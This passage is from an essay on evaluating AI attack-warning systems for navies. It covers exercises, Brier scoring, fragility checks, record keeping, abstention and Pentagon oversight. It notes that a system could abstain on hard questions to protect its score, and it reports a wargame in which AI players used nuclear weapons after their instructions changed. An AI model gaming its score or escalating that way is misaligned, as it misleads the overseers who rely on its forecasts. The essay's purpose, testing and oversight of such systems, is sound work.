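A navy can test the people as well as the software by staging an exercise. One team plays the adversary, writes down in advance whether it will attack, and produces the satellite images, intercepts and port gossip that its plan would generate. A real watch team then uses the system to assess this evidence. The testers know whether an attack was planned and can include as many attacks as they like.

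Testers can also change one thing at a time. They can compare two versions of a scenario in which the same fleet sails with the same tankers and hospital ships, once to attack and once to train, and only the evidence from shore differs. If the system estimates a 30% chance of attack in both, it is responding to the ships and missing the evidence of intent. The testers can then add planted news stories to the attack version and see how far the estimate falls.

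Detection rates from exercises are less precise than they look. A watch team that recognizes 36 of 40 staged attacks has a measured rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. That range accounts for chance but not for bias in the exercise. The team expects trouble because it knows it is in an exercise, and the people who invented the attacks may share the system designers' ideas of what an attack looks like.

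Having an AI play the adversary would allow many more runs, but its behavior may depend on its instructions. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They avoided war in the first two versions, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the designers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The designers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what caused the change. Still, testers shouldn't rely on an AI adversary until they have varied its instructions and seen how much its behavior changes.

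### Monitoring in service

Both the system and the adversary will keep changing after the system passes these tests. A new class of frigate may confuse the image classifier, or a satellite company may alter its file format. Monitoring covers the data feeds, the number of alarms, the accuracy of ordinary forecasts and how often officers overrule the system.

A system that normally flags 2% of days should produce about two flags in 90 days. Seven or more would be very unlikely by chance (about 0.2% if the days were independent), but staff can't tell from the count alone whether the software or the adversary has changed. They can investigate by running an old version on the same data. If only the new version is producing more flags, the cause is probably the software. If both are, either the adversary is behaving differently or a data feed has gone wrong, and the staff should check the feeds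 first because that is quick.

### Scoring on stand-in events

Real attacks are too rare to provide enough test cases, so testers also need to score a warning system's forecasts of related events that happen more often. "This landing ship will leave port within 72 hours" is a good forecast to score because a satellite image can show whether it was right. Another is "The adversary will test a missile this week."

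A staff that forecasts every three days whether each of 30 ships will sail collects about 3,650 forecasts a year. If ships sail in 10% of those windows, a constant forecast of 10% would have a Brier score of 0.09, and a system that scored 0.06 would have reduced that error by a third. Because ships leave together, the forecasts provide fewer independent tests, closer to 730 if ships usually sail in groups of five.

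The stand-ins should include some rare events, such as an unannounced missile launch or one warship ramming another. A system that is well calibrated around 10% may be badly wrong around 0.1%, where attack warning has to work. Out of 10,000 forecasts at 0.1%, about ten should come true, and any number from 4 to 17 would be consistent with good calibration. This check is loose, but it would expose a system whose 0.1% forecasts came true 1% of the time.

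Carrying the result over to attacks takes a separate argument. If an attack would require the landing group to sail, then

P(attack) = P(group sails) × P(attack | group sails).

A system might put the chance that a fleet sails at 30% and the chance that it attacks if it sails at 2%, which gives a 0.6% chance of attack. Years of scored sailing forecasts can support the 30% but provide no evidence for or against the 2%. If the right figure is 20%, the chance of attack is 6%, and the system's record on sailings would be the same.

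A navy probably hides an attack better than a routine sailing, because it has much more reason to, but the argument also assumes that it hides both equally well. The stand-ins therefore test the system on easier evidence than an attack would provide. I would treat a bad record on stand-ins as a strong reason to reject a system, and a good record as a reason to keep testing it.

### Checks for fragility

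Testers can learn a good deal without waiting for any outcome, by changing the inputs and watching the estimate.

| Change | What a sound system does | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one source | Moves by about as much as that source's evidence is worth | The warning depends on a source that nobody has examined |
| Repeat a report in different words | Stays where it was | The system counts copies as confirmation |
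| Make the data three weeks older | Drifts back towards the base rate | The system ignores dates |
| Reword the question | Gives the same answer | The phrasing is affecting the number |
| Change the model version | Scores at least as well on the same questions | The old test results no longer apply |

Each comparison needs several runs of each version. If identical inputs give estimates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a 4-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance. If the averages of 20 runs of each version differ by 4 points, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors and worth investigating.

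The estimated chance of an attack can rightly rise as the data behind it gets older. An image from this morning showing every submarine at its pier might lower the estimated daily chance from 0.05% to 0.01%. If the same image is three weeks old, the estimate should go most of the way back to 0.05%. A system that stays at 0.01% is not accounting for the image's age.

Testers can check the effect of rewording by asking the system both "Will they attack within seven days?" and "Will seven days pass without an attack?" The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If they are 8% and 85%, the missing seven points are larger than many of the thresholds for raising readiness.

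Changing the model version causes the most trouble in practice. The models inside Maven changed within a few months, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Testers can rerun a stored set of questions overnight, but they need to keep adding new ones because each new model has probably trained on more recent text that may include some of the answers.

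A system that displays 0.05% every day, whatever the evidence, would pass almost all of these checks. The checks can reveal instability, but establishing that a stable system is accurate requires comparing its estimates with what happened.

### Keeping the record

Someone can score a forecast years later only if the headquarters saved enough at the time. Each record should contain:

- the probability, the exact definition of the event, and when the window opened and closed
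- the time of the forecast and of the newest observation behind it
- a frozen copy of the inputs, since a link may lead to a page or database entry that has since changed
- the model, its version, its settings and the instructions it received
- who saw the forecast, and what they did about it
- the outcome, and who judged it.

The test record also has to include the days when the system raised no alarm. If a headquarters saves only the 20 alarms, it can count how many came before an attack, but it can't tell whether they came from 100 days or 10,000. It also has no record of the days when the system should have raised an alarm but didn't.

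The Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 tells software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The requirement covers how teams write and test software, not what the finished software predicts. Extending it to forecasts would take little new technology, although frozen copies of secret inputs would need a lot of protected storage.

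### Letting the system answer "don't know"

A displayed attack probability of 0.05% could mean that every sensor is working and the adversary's ports look normal, or that the satellite feed has failed and the software has fallen back on the base rate. The commander should treat these cases very differently, but a system that must always give a number will not show which one applies.

A useful "don't know" includes a reason and a range, such as "No image of the submarine base for four days; probability of attack between 0.5% and 5%." If raising readiness is worthwhile above 1%, this range doesn't settle whether to raise it, so the commander should send an aircraft to look. A range of 0.04% to 0.4% also spans a factor of ten, but all of it is below 1%, so the commander would not need to raise readiness.

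Testers must count abstentions in the system's score, or it can protect that score by abstaining whenever a question is hard. One solution is to score each "don't know" as though the system had answered with the base rate, and to publish how often it abstained in crises.

Language models need a specific test for whether they invent answers about things that don't exist. They did so up to 94% of the time on a benchmark called HalluLens, according to War on the Rocks. A tester could ask a warning system for the last known position of a frigate that no navy has ever built.

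Pentagon buyers now have some contract language to draw on. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that guidance issued in October 2026 says language models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. It is unclear whether the guidance binds a warning system. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the White House memo behind it exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

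### What a destroyer's executive officer should demand

The requirements so far are those of a headquarters. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, an essay of July 2026, takes the view of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command. John Babick is a retired naval officer, and most of his examples concern maintenance, logs and training. His demands apply just as well to warning:

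- It works fully offline.
- It exposes its reasoning, traces its conclusions to source data, and states its uncertainty.
- It doesn't destabilize the ship's networks.
- It measurably reduces the crew's workload.
- It fails loudly enough for the watch to notice.

Babick works for EdgeRunner, which sells AI that runs without a network connection, so his first demand, that the system work offline "without degradation", favors his employer's product. Requiring it to work offline is still reasonable, since an enemy can jam a ship's communications and the ship's own transmissions can reveal its position. But strategic warning cannot work offline without degradation, because most of the evidence about an adversary's ports and hospitals comes from outside the ship. After two days without a link, an onboard system can at best combine data from the ship's own sensors with two-day-old intelligence and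 show how old that intelligence is.

His other main worry is dependence. He points out that GPS weakened the fleet's skill at navigating by the stars, and expects AI to weaken other skills faster. He would have an executive officer ask what manual process remains if the tool fails, whether the crew can work without the tool, and whether the crew still has the ship's knowledge or it has moved into the software. An exercise can answer these questions if the testers switch the system off without notice halfway through and compare the watch team's performance with that of a team that never had it.

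### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, is about autonomy in weapons. As revised in 2023, it covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves and those that find and rank targets for an operator to choose. A program that only estimates the chance of an attack isn't part of a weapon, so the directive appears not to cover it, even if a commander fires because of the estimate.

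The Pentagon's testing rules are broader. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of "AI-enabled and autonomous systems", a term wide enough to include software that gives advice. According to the department's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the instruction above the manual covers systems and services that any part of the department acquires, by standard or non-standard routes. That wording covers a purchased warning system, but it is less clear whether replacing the language model inside a platform already in service would count as an acquisition.

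A warning system may not be tested thoroughly even if the rules cover it. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, War on the Rocks reports. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the office that wrote the manual cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* also acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for it are still emerging.

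Intelligence agencies have their own rules. Directive 203, which sets the probability bands, also lists accuracy among its standards for analysis. The agencies' 2020 ethics framework recommends testing AI, tracking its versions and reviewing it periodically, but it is only guidance. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, cover AI in general, including advisory systems. They call for traceability, and for testing throughout a system's life within a well-defined use. They set no minimum accuracy, so two allies could both claim to follow them even if their systems had very different false alarm rates.

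### The Navy's July 2026 strategy

The Navy's seven-page data and AI strategy is mainly about speed. Its key measure is Mean Time to Effect, the time from capturing new data to a military response, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy also adopts the Pentagon's position that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

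The Navy's strategy sets several deadlines for the end of December 2026. MeriTalk's *Navy strategy outlines roadmap to weaponize data AI* reports that by then the Navy plans to bring in at least five AI capabilities and turn its inventory of AI products into an authoritative registry. The Navy also plans an AI War Council that will approve in advance wartime changes to the rules on deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Neither account lists a deadline for measuring how accurate the tools are. In *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), the U.S. Navy says it will rapidly evaluate promising projects before full-scale use, but it does not define success. It also says it will push decisions about risk to "the lowest level". A local commander may know best what a tool is for, but is unlikely to have enough scored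 forecasts to judge it.

The case for speed is serious, because reports go unread while a navy waits for perfect software. The strategy's trade-off seems right to me for a tool that finds reports, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not for a number that might justify a strike. Shadow running would ease the conflict. The Navy could install a new model within 30 days and have it forecast those 30 ships without showing anyone the results. That would yield 300 scored forecasts a month, enough to catch a gross failure before anyone relied on the model. The new registry would be a natural place to publish the scores.

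### Outside evaluations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, reviews how the Pentagon oversees the responsible use of AI. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible for this oversight had filled three of its 10 authorized positions at that time.

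The Pentagon's working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan were unfinished in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but officials told the Government Accountability Office they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

GAO describes Maven as a tool that detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, but its audit examined oversight and did not test accuracy. The Pentagon's own 2024 figures, which put Maven's object recognition at roughly 60%, aren't an independent evaluation either. An independent evaluation of Maven or a Navy warning tool may exist, most likely in the annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office. The department's priority AI projects were due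 to give their first demonstrations in July 2026, but War on the Rocks reported in August that the department had missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.
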